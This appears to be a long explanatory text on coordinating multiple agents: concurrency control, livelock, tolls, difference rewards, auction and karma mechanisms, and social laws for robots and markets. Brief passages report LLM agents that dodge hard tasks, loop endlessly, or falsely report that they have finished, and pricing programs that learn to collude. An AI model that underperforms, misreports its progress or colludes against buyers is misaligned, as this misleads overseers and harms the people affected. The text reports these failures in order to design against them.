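An agent can't block others while it works on its own copy of a shared resource. When it submits its changes, the platform checks whether the original has changed since the agent read it. If so, the submission fails and the agent redoes its work on the new version. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency control. In a demonstration in *MPAC* (2026), two agents planned repairs that touched the same login files. A coordinator warned them of the overlap, one submitted first, and the other fetched the new version and tried again.

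An agent must repeat its work when its submission fails because another agent has changed the file, so long tasks may never finish. If a task takes thirty minutes and other agents change the file every ten, every submission will fail. To prevent this, the platform can let an agent lock the file after a few failures.

Agents that write to a shared file without first checking for conflicts can lose work even when no deadlock occurs. In a test in *Aegis OS* (2026), three coding agents wrote directly to one file, and only the last agent's feature survived. None of them had to wait, so a deadlock detector would not have caught the problem. With a check before each write, the system caught all ten conflicts in ten trials in which agents edited the same line.

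Changes to different lines can also conflict, for example when one agent renames a function and another adds code that uses the old name. *CodeCRDT* (2025) merges edits automatically, character by character, but a preliminary inspection of 60 runs found that roughly 5–10% had conflicts in meaning. *Aegis OS* caught ten out of ten such conflicts by compiling the merged code before saving it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that agents declare what they will read as well as what they will write, since a plan based on an outdated version of a file may be wrong even if no other agent edits the same lines.

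Strict checks can also leave agents waiting. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, a single small error halted the system, and many agents rushed to fix it at once. An agent that checked and merged everyone's work also became a bottleneck, because the work of hundreds of agents had to pass through it. Lin removed that agent and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, with a final clean-up before release. Tolerating errors in this way is reasonable for an experimental web browser but not for software that moves money.

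In Cursor's final design, planning agents assign tasks, and each worker uses its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. The system handled about 1,000 submissions an hour at its peak. Cursor's reports cover its own product and include no controlled comparison, so they are better evidence of what went wrong than of how much each change helped.

### Exchanges that never end

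Removing locks doesn't guarantee progress. After Cursor switched to optimistic concurrency control, its agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without making progress. This is close to livelock, and a wait-for graph can't reveal it because no agent is waiting for another.

Language models fall into livelock especially easily when they converse. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes polite loops, in which an agent keeps making the same rejected proposal in new words. In a related failure, the other side keeps asking for something the agent isn't allowed to do, such as signing a confidentiality agreement, and the agent keeps declining. Rewording can't resolve this standoff. The paper uses a fixed program to detect it, so that ending it doesn't depend on the models' judgement.

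*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an exchange between two agents that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers deliberately caused it by telling each agent to answer the other with a follow-up question. In an earlier exchange that looked like an accidental loop, a user had kept prompting the agents. The experiment shows that one instruction can start a loop that nothing in the system will stop, but not that agents often fall into such loops unprompted.

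In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public projects for loops that could run without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no cap on the number of turns, and five of the loops could use up an outside tool's call limit. These are faults in the code, not recorded breakdowns, and the search missed at least seven others.

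Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, running time and the size of the message history. A limit has to cover the whole loop. If a reviewing agent can call a writing agent any number of times, limiting the writing agent to ten turns per call won't end the exchange, but a limit of 50 turns for the two agents combined will.

A turn limit will also stop some runs that are going well. The platform can reduce this by tracking progress separately, for example by counting newly passed tests, and stopping a run early only when the count has stayed flat for several turns. *Loop Engineering* (2026) likewise recommends using evidence to decide when a task is complete, because an agent may wrongly report that it has finished. When the platform does stop a run, it should save the last version that passed its tests, release the agents' locks, and either refer the disagreement to a person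 or settle it with a fixed tie-break rule.

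## Making each agent's objective match the system's goal

Locks and turn limits restrain agents without changing their objectives, so an agent that gains by breaking a rule still has an incentive to get around it. A designer can also change the score each agent tries to improve, so that anything that raises the agent's score also raises the system's. A fleet operator can do this in its cars' software, while a road authority has to use charges or credits.

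### Two roads and a toll

In a simpler version of the delivery vans' choice between two roads, traffic is a continuous flow and no single car noticeably affects travel times. The main road always takes an hour. The shortcut takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. As with the vans, every selfish driver takes the shortcut, and every trip takes an hour.

If a planner could divide the traffic, the average trip would take

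x · x + (1 − x) · 1 hours,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, as it was for the vans.

Selfish drivers overuse the shortcut because they ignore the delay they cause others. A toll can charge them for that delay. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the right toll for a road as its flow under the best split, multiplied by the rate at which its travel time rises with flow. For the shortcut this is 1/2 × 1, or the monetary value of half an hour, and for the main road it is zero. When a fraction x of the traffic takes the shortcut, its travel time plus toll is now equivalent to x + 1/2 hours, which equals the main road's one hour when x is 1/2.

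The toll alone leaves every driver as badly off as before. Those on the shortcut drive for half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour, while those on the main road drive for an hour. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) cites a general result that such tolls don't reduce drivers' costs, including the toll, when delay increases linearly with traffic. The average saving of a quarter of an hour per trip goes to the authority as revenue. Drivers have good reason to oppose the toll if the authority keeps this revenue. If it instead divides the revenue equally among all drivers, whichever road they take, each driver's cost falls to the equivalent of 45 minutes.

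The toll also depends on a traffic forecast. In *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), an authority that expects only a quarter of the traffic sets the toll at 1/4. If all the traffic arrives, drivers fill the shortcut until x + 1/4 = 1, so three quarters of them take it. The average trip then takes about 0.81 hours, which is better than with no toll but worse than with the best split.

Tolls matter more when delay rises steeply. If the shortcut took x⁴ hours, the best split would bring the average down to about 0.47 hours, and the price of anarchy would be about 2.15. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), this ratio has no upper limit as the delay curves get steeper. But the paper also cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore. Even perfect tolls would then save at most about 18% of travel time there.

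### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

A designer who controls the agents' software can build the toll into their scores. An agent's difference reward is the system's value with the agent minus the system's value without it:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

Agent i's reward is G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where z is what all the agents do, z₋ᵢ is the same with agent i removed, and G is the system's value. Agent i cannot change G(z₋ᵢ), so any choice that raises its reward raises G(z) by the same amount.

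Suppose 100 cars use the two roads, and the shortcut takes n/100 hours when n cars are on it. The system's value is the total travel time with a minus sign. The cars on the shortcut spend n²/100 hours between them, and would spend (n − 1)²/100 if one of them were absent. That car's difference reward is therefore

−(2n − 1)/100,

compared with −1 for a car on the main road. The fiftieth car on the shortcut gets −0.99 and stays there. A fifty-first would get −1.01, so it takes the main road, and the cars settle on the best split without paying anyone. The fiftieth car's own trip accounts for 0.50 of its 0.99 hours. The other 0.49 is the delay it causes to 49 other cars, which is almost exactly the toll.

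It would be simpler to score each car on the system's value alone, but 99 other cars also affect that value, so a car that learns from experience could hardly tell whether its own choice had helped. Subtracting what the value would have been without the car removes much of this noise, but someone has to calculate it. That is easy with a known formula for delay, but on a real road it takes a traffic model, and the model's errors end up in the reward.

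### What a potential game guarantees

In a potential game, a single function changes by exactly as much as any agent's payoff when that agent alone changes its action. With difference rewards, the system's value is such a function.

A potential game with a finite number of possible actions always has an equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random. Agents will reach one if they take turns changing their actions to improve their own payoffs. Each improvement raises the potential function, so the agents can never return to an earlier combination of actions and must eventually stop.

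The equilibrium that agents reach in a potential game may still be poor. The two roads with selfish drivers also form a potential game. Its potential function is the negative of the sum of 1/100 + 2/100 + ... + n/100 hours for the n cars on the shortcut and one hour for each car on the main road. Selfish drivers therefore converge just as reliably, but they end up with almost everyone on the shortcut.

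Agents can also fail to converge if they all change their choices at once. Suppose all 100 cars are on the main road, each with a difference reward of −1, and all notice at the same time that the shortcut is empty. They all switch, find that their rewards have fallen to −1.99, and all switch back, which is a livelock. Letting only one car reconsider at a time prevents this.

Even agents that perfectly share the system's goal can settle on a plan that isn't the best one. Suppose two robots inspect sites, and a site's value counts only once however many robots visit it. Site X is worth 10, Y is worth 9 and Z is worth 1. Robot A can reach X or Y, and robot B can reach X or Z. The best plan sends A to Y and B to X, for a total of 19. But if A is at X and B is at Z, the total is 11 and neither robot can improve it alone. Moving only A to Y would lower the total to 10, as would moving only B to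 X.

Formulas in Paccagnan and Marden's *The Risks and Rewards of Conditioning Noncooperative Designs to Additional Information* imply that, in problems of this kind, difference rewards guarantee only half of the best possible value in the worst equilibrium. When at most two robots can choose the same site, giving each robot at a shared site half of its value raises the guarantee to two thirds. In the example, B would then receive 5 by joining A at X, so it would leave Z, and A would move to Y for 9. The robots reach the best plan because B's reward for joining A at X is larger than the value B adds there.

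The best division depends on how many agents might choose the same site. Suppose the true maximum is three, but the designer knows only that it is no more than ten. By the same formulas, a rule designed for ten guarantees 63.2% of the best value, one designed for three guarantees 63.6%, and one designed for two guarantees only 59.0%. Compared with designing for ten, guessing two lowers the guarantee about ten times as much as guessing three raises it, so the designer should plan for the upper limit.

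Some goals also need more information than local rewards contain. Li and Marden (2011), in *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design*, prove this for agents that must agree on the average of their starting values while seeing only their neighbours. Suppose four sensors in a line start with readings of 20, 0, 0 and 0, which average 5. Adding a fifth sensor with a reading of 0 at the far end lowers the average to 4, but every sensor in the longer line sees the same readings around it as some sensor in the shorter one. So if agreeing on 5 is an equilibrium in the shorter line, it is also an equilibrium in the longer line, where 5 is the wrong average. Li and Marden solve this for a broad class of problems by having each agent keep a running estimate of the missing information and update it with its neighbours.

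### Payments that make honesty pay

Difference rewards work when the designer knows the value of each outcome. At a junction, only the car's owner knows how much waiting matters to them, and the owner has a reason to exaggerate. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) that if owners give up nothing by claiming to be in a hurry, the system might as well pick which car goes first at random.

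Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments remove this incentive. Each agent reports how much it values every outcome, the manager chooses the outcome with the highest total, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose cars A, B and C reach a junction together and cross one at a time. Each turn of waiting costs A 6 cents, B 4 cents and C 1 cent.

1. The manager finds the cheapest order, which is A, B, C. B waits one turn and C waits two, for a total cost of 6 cents.
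2. Without A, B would go at once and C would wait one turn. A's presence costs B 4 cents and C 1 cent, so A pays 5 cents.
3. B delays only C, so it pays 1 cent. C delays nobody and pays nothing.

If B claimed that waiting cost it 7 cents a turn, it would go first but pay 7 cents for delaying A and C. If it tells the truth, it waits one turn and pays 1 cent, for a total cost of 5 cents including the wait. Each car ends up with the system's value minus the best value the others could have had without it, so honesty is best for the same reason that difference rewards work.

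The manager needs a lot of information and computing power. It needs the cost of every possible outcome to every car, and it has to find the best outcome, then solve the problem again for each car that might owe a payment, leaving that car out. Eight cars can cross in 40,320 orders, but sorting them by waiting cost is enough when they all take equally long to cross and each uses the whole junction. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) notes that finding the winners is NP-hard when cars can reserve different combinations of space and time. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

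When more cars keep arriving, a car can also gain by misreporting its waiting cost. Suppose a car with a waiting cost of 4 cents per round faces one with a cost of 5, and expects a newcomer with a cost of 6 in the next round. If it reports honestly, it loses twice and waits two rounds, at a total cost of 8 cents. If it reports 6, it can win now and pay 5 cents. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) proposes payments that take future arrivals into account and restore the incentive to be honest. To use them, the manager must know how waiting costs vary among drivers, and one version needs considerable computing power when there are more than seven lanes.

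### Selling right of way

Simpler auctions charge winners either their own bid or a price set by other bids. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes one for a junction where cars reserve space and time. Each driver adds a bid to the usual reservation request. The manager collects bids for a fixed period, picks the winners and starts a new round. It must do all this before the cars arrive.

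Vasirani and Ossowski simulated this auction in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014). Drivers who bid high had about 30% less delay than those who bid low. Bidding high helps less in heavy traffic, because a driver can bid only when close to the junction and must first queue like everyone else. A winner whose estimated arrival time changes may also have to bid again, against different cars, and could lose.

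If a junction serves one car per round and every round brings a higher bidder, a driver who bids low never crosses. The manager can prevent this by adding credit for waiting. Suppose it caps bids at 50 cents and adds 1 cent for each round a car has waited. A car that bids 5 cents then outranks every new arrival after 46 rounds, so only a limited number of cars can go ahead of it. However, an urgent car will sometimes wait behind a less urgent one that has waited longer, and any payments meant to reward honesty must take the credits into account.

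Some evidence suggests that such credits need not slow traffic as a whole. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) modified two widely used traffic-light systems, making the choice of green phases depend on accumulated waiting time and ending them early when few cars were using them. In a simulation of main roads in Esslingen, Germany, the changes improved several measures of fairness without reducing efficiency. *Fair and Safe* (2025) instead tracks how often each vehicle has recently had priority, so that none can monopolise a junction.

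The advantage to the rich is harder to remove. A bid measures how much a driver will pay, which depends on wealth as well as urgency. A rich driver may outbid a poorer one who is late for work, and the result will still count as efficient by the auction's measure. Returning the revenue equally to all drivers would compensate people who wait, but the rich would still go first whenever they chose to pay. *CARMA* (2022) observes that letting drivers trade a fixed allowance of road credits has the same problem.

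### Letting aggressive drivers go first

*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) uses drivers' behaviour instead of money to decide the order in which they go. The system observes each driver for five seconds with cameras or laser sensors and scores aggressiveness from speeding, overtaking and sudden lane changes. Drivers then go in order from most to least aggressive. Chandra and Manocha argue that under other rules, an impatient driver placed late in the order may go anyway and cause a collision.

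They compared four ways of ordering simulated cars at a four-way junction. The table shows the percentage of collisions.

| Who goes first | 20% chance that a driver is aggressive | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive driver | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Highest money bid | 2.48 | 8.29 |
| First to arrive | 7.18 | 15.87 |
| Random order | 14.79 | 37.77 |

In a separate comparison with other planning methods, deadlocks occurred in 0.1% of *GamePlan* runs with four cars and 0.2% with ten. These results support giving way to a driver who will push in regardless. They are weaker evidence on whether the rule is good in the long run, because the simulated drivers had fixed temperaments and couldn't learn that aggression is rewarded.

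Chandra and Manocha reply that a calm driver loses by acting aggressively. In their model, going earlier saves time but brings more risk. If a driver with a true aggressiveness score of 2 acts aggressively enough to overtake one with a score of 5, each unit of improvement in position gains the driver 2 but carries a risk worth 5. The calculation has the same form as an auction payment, but nobody collects the 5, so it deters drivers only if they feel that much risk themselves. A self-driving taxi feels none, and its owner could program it to speed up for the five seconds before each junction.

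The model also treats aggressiveness as the driver's true urgency, so a careful driver on the way to hospital ranks last. A rule for connected vehicles in *Real-Time Distributed Automation Of Road Intersections* (2021) has a similar weakness. It calculates priority partly from speed, so a car can raise its priority by approaching faster. An enforced speed limit would reduce the problem.

*GamePlan*'s test with human drivers was very small. In one encounter with the system, a driver it had rated conservative gave way to an aggressive one. In another, without the system, the aggressive driver and a neutral one both stopped, and neither moved for eight seconds. The aggressive driver faced a different person each time, so the test can't separate the system's effect from that of the drivers' personalities.

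### Earning credit by giving way

Karma systems give each car a budget of credits, called karma, that can't be bought with money. A car spends karma to go first and earns it by giving way. Suppose car A has 9 credits and bids 4, while car B has 6 and bids 1. A goes first and gives the 4 credits it bid to B, leaving A with 5 and B with 10. B can then bid more at its next junction, whichever car it meets there.

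In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) explain why a karma economy discourages false claims of urgency. A car that bids high when it isn't in a hurry has less karma to spend when it is. No authority has to check the claim, and cars that will never meet again still have a reason to give way.

Censi and colleagues tested the idea on 200 simulated agents, which averaged about 100 encounters each over 1,000 days. At each encounter, a car was equally likely to be urgent, with a waiting cost of 3, or not urgent, with a cost of 0. Choosing at random which car waits would result in an average cost of 1.5 per encounter. A central planner who knew every car's urgency could reduce this to 0.75, since one car still has to wait when both are urgent.

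The computed equilibria depended on how much agents valued the future. When agents counted each later encounter at 85% of the one before, the outcome was close to the planner's in efficiency and fairness. Agents that cared only about the present bid all their karma whenever they were urgent and did much worse, though still better than random choice. Karma therefore suits cars that are likely to keep using the roads, but not cars passing through once.

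Elokda and colleagues (2024) tested karma on 400 people recruited online. They played in 20 groups of 20, for 50 rounds, starting with 9 credits each. In every round, the computer paired the players at random and showed each player their own urgency, and the players had ten seconds to bid. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency, and the computer divided all the winning bids equally among the group.

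Nineteen of the 20 groups beat the average result of random allocation, with results ranging from −0.9% to 17.3%. The median gain was about 5% when high urgency was common and moderate, and 9% when it was rare and severe. Always choosing the more urgent player would have gained about 33% and 50% in those two cases, so players achieved less than a fifth of what was possible. Many bid too much when their urgency was low. Players whose bids were within about one credit of the equilibrium strategy came close to the full benefit. Software could presumably bid that close to equilibrium more consistently than people with ten seconds to think.

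The researchers ranked the players by their results and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Nine of the ten groups did better with karma. The bottom tenth did worse, and was mostly people who had stopped playing. The computer bid zero for them, so they accumulated credits but almost never won. A car with faulty bidding software could starve in the same way, but a junction could bid automatically for any car whose balance has reached the maximum.

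Food banks in the United States already use a similar system, in which they bid shares for donated food and get the spent shares back through daily redistribution. That system has a limited number of known members. On public roads, an owner could register extra cars to collect the starting credits, so the authority would need to tie each account to a licensed vehicle in regular use. Ambulances would need a separate rule, because under a karma budget their emergencies would count the same as anyone else's.

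### Rewards for agents that learn

Language-model agents face the same problem when developers train them as a team and give every member the same score, because an agent can do little and still be rewarded for its partner's work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with the result after removing one agent, as a difference reward does. In tests where one agent thought about a maths problem and another solved it, this method often improved results, but the gains varied between models and problem sets.

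Such work is still rare. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveyed 69 papers on assigning credit when training language models, and only six involved multiple agents.

With software agents, unlike cars, a developer can find out what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), when the written record of a run contains everything that affects what happens next, a program can restart the run from any message, change that message and let the agents continue. But judging each message this way takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the amount rises with the number of messages and the length of the run. A run with 200 messages would need at least 200 partial reruns.

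Chance increases the number of runs needed to estimate an agent's contribution. Suppose luck typically moves a team's score by 10 points, and an agent's real contribution is 1 point. With independent runs, reducing the typical error to 1 point would take about 200 pairs of runs. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this noise by using the same random events in both runs of a pair, so that the agent's choice is the main thing that differs. The method requires tools that always give the same answer or whose answers the developer has stored.

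None of these methods corrects a badly chosen goal. Suppose letting a side-road car into traffic would delay three main-road cars by six seconds each. An agent that minimises total delay will hold the side-road car for another six seconds, because that is less than the 18 seconds of delay from letting it in. The agent will make the same choice each time, so the car never gets in. If the goal is instead to minimise the sum of squared waiting times, making a car that has already waited 60 seconds wait six more adds 66² − 60², or 756. The agent will therefore let the car in, which adds only 3 × 6², or 108.

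The designer also has to decide whose gains count. Suppose a platform rewards the two pricing programs from the earlier example for what each adds to the sellers' combined profit. Raising the price from $6 to $10 brings in another $400 a day, so the programs learn to keep the price at $10, and better training makes them do so more reliably. If the platform also counts the $400 that buyers lose, the programs gain nothing by raising the price.

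## Limiting the actions agents may take

Tolls and difference rewards change agents' incentives but leave every action available. A designer can also forbid some actions. A ban requires no payments and no access to the agents' software, and removing options sometimes leaves every agent better off.

### Closing a road to speed up traffic

Suppose 100 cars drive to work each morning by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow road, where the travel time is half a minute multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 55 minutes. The northern route begins with its narrow road, and the southern route ends with its narrow road. The cars split evenly, 50 to each route, so each trip takes 25 + 55 = 80 minutes.

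The city then opens a short link that lets cars use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A driver who tries it alone gets to work in about 51 minutes, so everyone switches. Both narrow roads now carry 100 cars, and each trip takes 50 + 50 = 100 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because swapping either narrow road for a wide one would make the trip 105 minutes. Closing the link would save each driver 20 minutes.

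The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968. Oesterle and Sharon (2023) reduce it to a two-player game in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*. Actions a and c correspond to the original routes and b to the link. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table shows only one player's.

| Player's own action | Payoff if the other picks a | Payoff if the other picks b | Payoff if the other picks c |
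|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Action b gives a player a higher payoff than a or c whatever the other player does, so both choose b and get 1 each. If the designer forbids b, there are two pure equilibria. In each, one player chooses a, the other chooses c, and both get 2.

The players still have to settle who takes which route. If each chooses between a and c at random with even odds, they pick different routes half the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 1, the same as before the ban. This is also an equilibrium, because a and c give the same expected payoff against a player who chooses this way. Oesterle and Sharon consider only pure equilibria, so they count the ban as doubling the total payoff from 2 to 4. If mixed equilibria count too, the worst equilibrium is no better than before, so the ban also needs an enforced tie-break, such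 as sending the car with the lower ID by route a.

Tie-breaks matter less in large groups. If all 100 drivers flipped a coin to choose between the northern and southern routes, the average trip would take only about 15 seconds longer than if they split evenly.

### Laws for robots that share a floor

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, study such rules for robots with different programmers. Without rules, the robots would have to negotiate or call a central controller every time their paths crossed. A single programmer could instead plan every move, but would have to replan whenever a robot joined or left. A social law such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions and leaves each programmer free to decide where a robot goes.

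The strictness of the law can greatly affect how quickly robots reach their destinations. On a grid with 100 rows and 100 columns, a very strict law could make all robots follow one winding loop through every square. They would never collide, but a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the square just behind it.

Under a better law, the robots circulate, each travelling from near the bottom right corner to the top left corner by any shortest path that avoids the top row until the end. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. All these shortest paths have the same length, so a robot that set off earlier is always closer to the top left corner, and two robots can't be on the same square. A robot can still choose a path that passes through its destination. On a grid with n rows and n columns and fewer than n robots, each robot reaches any destination within 4n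 steps, or 400 on this grid.

Shoham and Tennenholtz allow more direct trips when there are far fewer robots, on the order of the square root of n. Robots travel along a coarse network of one-way lanes and leave it only near their destinations. A trip that would take t steps on an empty floor takes about t + 2n steps on a large grid. Robots spend most of the extra time parked, so long trips use hardly any extra energy. At junctions, the robot that arrived first goes first, and robots moving along columns win ties. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that simply yielding to the right quickly leads to deadlock, as it did for the four cars at the crossroads.

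### Why a useful law can be hard to find

In one general model, a law is a list of constraints, each of which forbids an action under some condition. The designer also lists the situations that agents may need to move between, such as being at a particular loading bay. A law is useful if an agent in any of these situations always has a legal plan for reaching any other, whatever the other agents legally do. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but may also forbid a move that the agent needs.

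Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. It is therefore NP-hard, like picking the winners in a complex junction auction, although a computer can check a proposed law quickly. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a search for a law:

1. Each variable in the puzzle, such as x, becomes a pair of opposite actions, "x" and "not x".
2. Each condition in the puzzle, such as "x or y or not z", becomes a gate that the agent must pass.
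3. An action opens a gate only if the condition includes it and the law forbids the opposite action.

Finding a law that lets the agent through every gate therefore solves the puzzle. With 40 variables, there are about a trillion ways to forbid one action from each pair.

Finding a law is hard, but this is less of an obstacle because a designer has to do it only once, before the agents start. The search is also easier in some systems, for example when an agent's state splits into separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. The time needed then grows at a manageable rate with the number of states. But 30 parts with two settings each produce about a billion states, so a designer should still keep the model small.

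### Forbidding as little as possible

A system may have many useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggest choosing a minimal one, which means that no other useful law allows everything it allows and more. Their example is a circular track where vehicles move between stations and can see two stations in each direction. Making every vehicle move clockwise all the time would prevent collisions, but two narrower rules are enough:

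1. A vehicle may not stay where it is if there is another vehicle at the station directly behind it.
2. A vehicle may reverse only if the two stations behind it are empty.

A vehicle can always move forward safely under these rules. If another vehicle is at the next station, that vehicle must move forward too. If the nearest vehicle ahead is two stations away, that vehicle must not reverse. Every vehicle can therefore reach every station, and it can also stop or reverse when there is enough room. This flexibility is useful if the vehicles' tasks change, for example if one later has to wait at a station for a part.

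A minimal law isn't always the only one. The mirror image of these rules, in which vehicles can always move anti-clockwise, works equally well.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a useful law stays useful after lifting even one of its bans is NP-hard, which makes it hard to find a minimal law by lifting bans one by one. They give a fast method for two agents that each have a fixed plan to protect. It goes through one agent's plan step by step, checks every action the other agent could take, and forbids only those that would prevent the first agent from following its plan. It then does the same for the other agent's plan.

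Minimal laws can require better sensors than stricter ones. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of overtaking on a country road. This is safe only if drivers can see oncoming traffic, so a total ban may be better at night. On the circular track, a vehicle with a broken rear sensor might stop in front of another. Always moving clockwise requires no sensors, so it would be the safer law for a fleet whose sensors are unreliable.

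All of this work assumes that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998), in *stable social laws*, acknowledges that agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein make a similar objection. In the road example, if everyone else stays off the closed link, a driver who uses it saves almost half an hour. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) includes among the field's basic questions what happens when some agents break the law. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) describes later research on laws that are robust to self-interested or hostile agents. A concrete barrier would keep drivers off the link, but where a barrier is impossible, the ban needs a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it.

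### Searching for the best ban

Oesterle and Sharon assume only that agents can't take forbidden actions, not that they will do whatever the law requires. Within those limits, each agent pursues its own payoff. The designer chooses one set of permitted actions for everyone and scores the restricted game by the total payoff in its worst pure equilibrium.

When an action is a quantity, such as how much to produce, there are infinitely many possible bans. Oesterle and Sharon narrow the search by observing that if no player gains by leaving an equilibrium, removing actions that nobody uses in it won't change that. A ban can therefore remove the worst equilibrium only if it forbids an action that some player uses in it. In the Braess matrix, both players still choose b if a or c is forbidden, so only a ban on b is worth trying.

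The Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor (SOAR) algorithm relies on an equilibrium oracle, a routine that returns the worst equilibrium under a given ban.

1. Start with no ban and use the oracle to find the worst equilibrium.
2. List the actions that players use in that equilibrium.
3. For each listed action, create a new ban that also forbids a small range around it.
4. Score each new ban with the oracle and add it to a queue, unless the search has already examined it.
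5. Take the next ban from the queue and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.
6. Return the ban with the highest score.

The search continues from a ban even if its score is lower than before, because forbidding a little more may raise the score again.

Oesterle and Sharon prove that the algorithm finds the best ban under several assumptions. Each action must be a single number within a limited range, and the permitted actions must form a finite number of intervals. The small range in step 3 must be narrow enough, every ban must leave at least one pure equilibrium, and the oracle must always be right.

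The oracle is the hardest part to supply. Oesterle and Sharon build one for games in which payoffs are quadratic functions of the players' actions. It calculates each player's best permitted reply and, if the original equilibrium is no longer allowed, has the players reply to each other repeatedly until their choices settle. A designer with a different kind of game would need another oracle. If the oracle missed a bad equilibrium, the search could recommend a harmful ban.

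The proven upper bound on the number of oracle calls grows exponentially with the range of actions, but in tests on a market game the number grew only with the square of the range. The curve Oesterle and Sharon fitted to their results implies about 98,000 calls for the market in the next example.

### A cap that helps only the sellers

In a Cournot game, sellers choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Oesterle and Sharon's example has two sellers, a price of 120 minus total output, and a cost of 12 per unit. If one seller produces q, the other earns most by producing 54 − q/2, so they reach equilibrium when both produce 36. The price is then 48, and each seller earns 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296.

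Suppose a rule caps each seller's output at 27. If one seller produces 27, the other would prefer to produce 40.5, so both produce the full 27. The price rises to 66, and each seller's profit rises to 27 × 54 = 1,458. Oesterle and Sharon consider this a very strong case for a restriction because every player gains.

But the buyers aren't players in this game. Their benefit is the consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. Here it equals half the square of total output. Total welfare is this surplus plus the sellers' profits.

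| Rule for each seller | Price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each produces 36) | 48 | 1,296 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| Produce at most 27 | 66 | 1,458 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| Produce at least 45 | 30 | 810 | 4,050 | 5,670 |
| Produce at least 54 | 12 | 0 | 5,832 | 5,832 |

The cap gives the two sellers an extra 324 between them and costs buyers 1,134. It has the same effect as a cartel quota, an agreement to produce less and charge more. A designer maximizing total welfare would instead require each seller to produce at least 54, which brings the price down to cost.

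That minimum can fail because it leaves the sellers with no profit. If the sellers may also shut down, one of them can stop producing without losing anything. The other then has the market to itself, produces 54 and earns 2,916. Total welfare falls to 4,374, the same as under the cap. A minimum of 45 avoids this because both sellers still make a profit, and it achieves 97% of the highest possible welfare.

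The search algorithm can use any score the designer gives it, including one that counts buyers. Oesterle and Sharon added up the players' payoffs, which works for Braess's paradox because the drivers bear all the delay. In a market where only the sellers are players, a quota can raise that score at buyers' expense, so the score has to include people outside the game, as with the two pricing programs. The same applies to a limit on bids in an auction and to the Cournot markets with language-model sellers in which *Institutional AI* studies collusion.

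### Bans that make things worse

The algorithm also searches for the least restrictive of the best bans. In this market, it would forbid only outputs between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108, rather than cap output at 27. Oesterle and Sharon describe 27 each as the only remaining equilibrium, but their own list of cases includes two more at exactly this boundary.

If one seller produces 27, the other would like to produce 40.5 but can't. Its two nearest options, 27 and 54, are equally profitable. If it chooses 54, the first seller's best reply is still 27, so neither gains by changing. The seller producing 54 then earns 1,458 and the other earns 729, for a total of 2,187, compared with 2,592 without any ban. By the paper's standard, the supposedly best ban therefore allows a worse outcome than no ban. Forbidding everything between 27 and 55 removes the extra equilibria, so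 a designer should extend the ban slightly past such boundaries.

Narrower bans can backfire too. If a rule forbids only outputs between 31 and 37, both sellers raise their output to 37 and earn 1,258 each, less than before. If it forbids outputs between 30 and 45, one seller produces 30 and the other 45. Their total profit falls to 2,475, although buyers gain more than the sellers lose.

A ban can also leave no pure equilibrium. Suppose two taxis wait at a depot and neither gains by leaving. The city then closes the depot, so each taxi must wait on one of two streets. Taxi A earns more when it is alone, while taxi B earns more by following A and picking up A's customers. Whichever streets they choose, one of them would earn more by moving. If they keep reacting to each other, they end up in a livelock. Designers should therefore rerun the search for equilibria after imposing a ban, just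 as they must redraw the wait-for graph after changing an ordering rule.

### The same rule for everyone, or different rules

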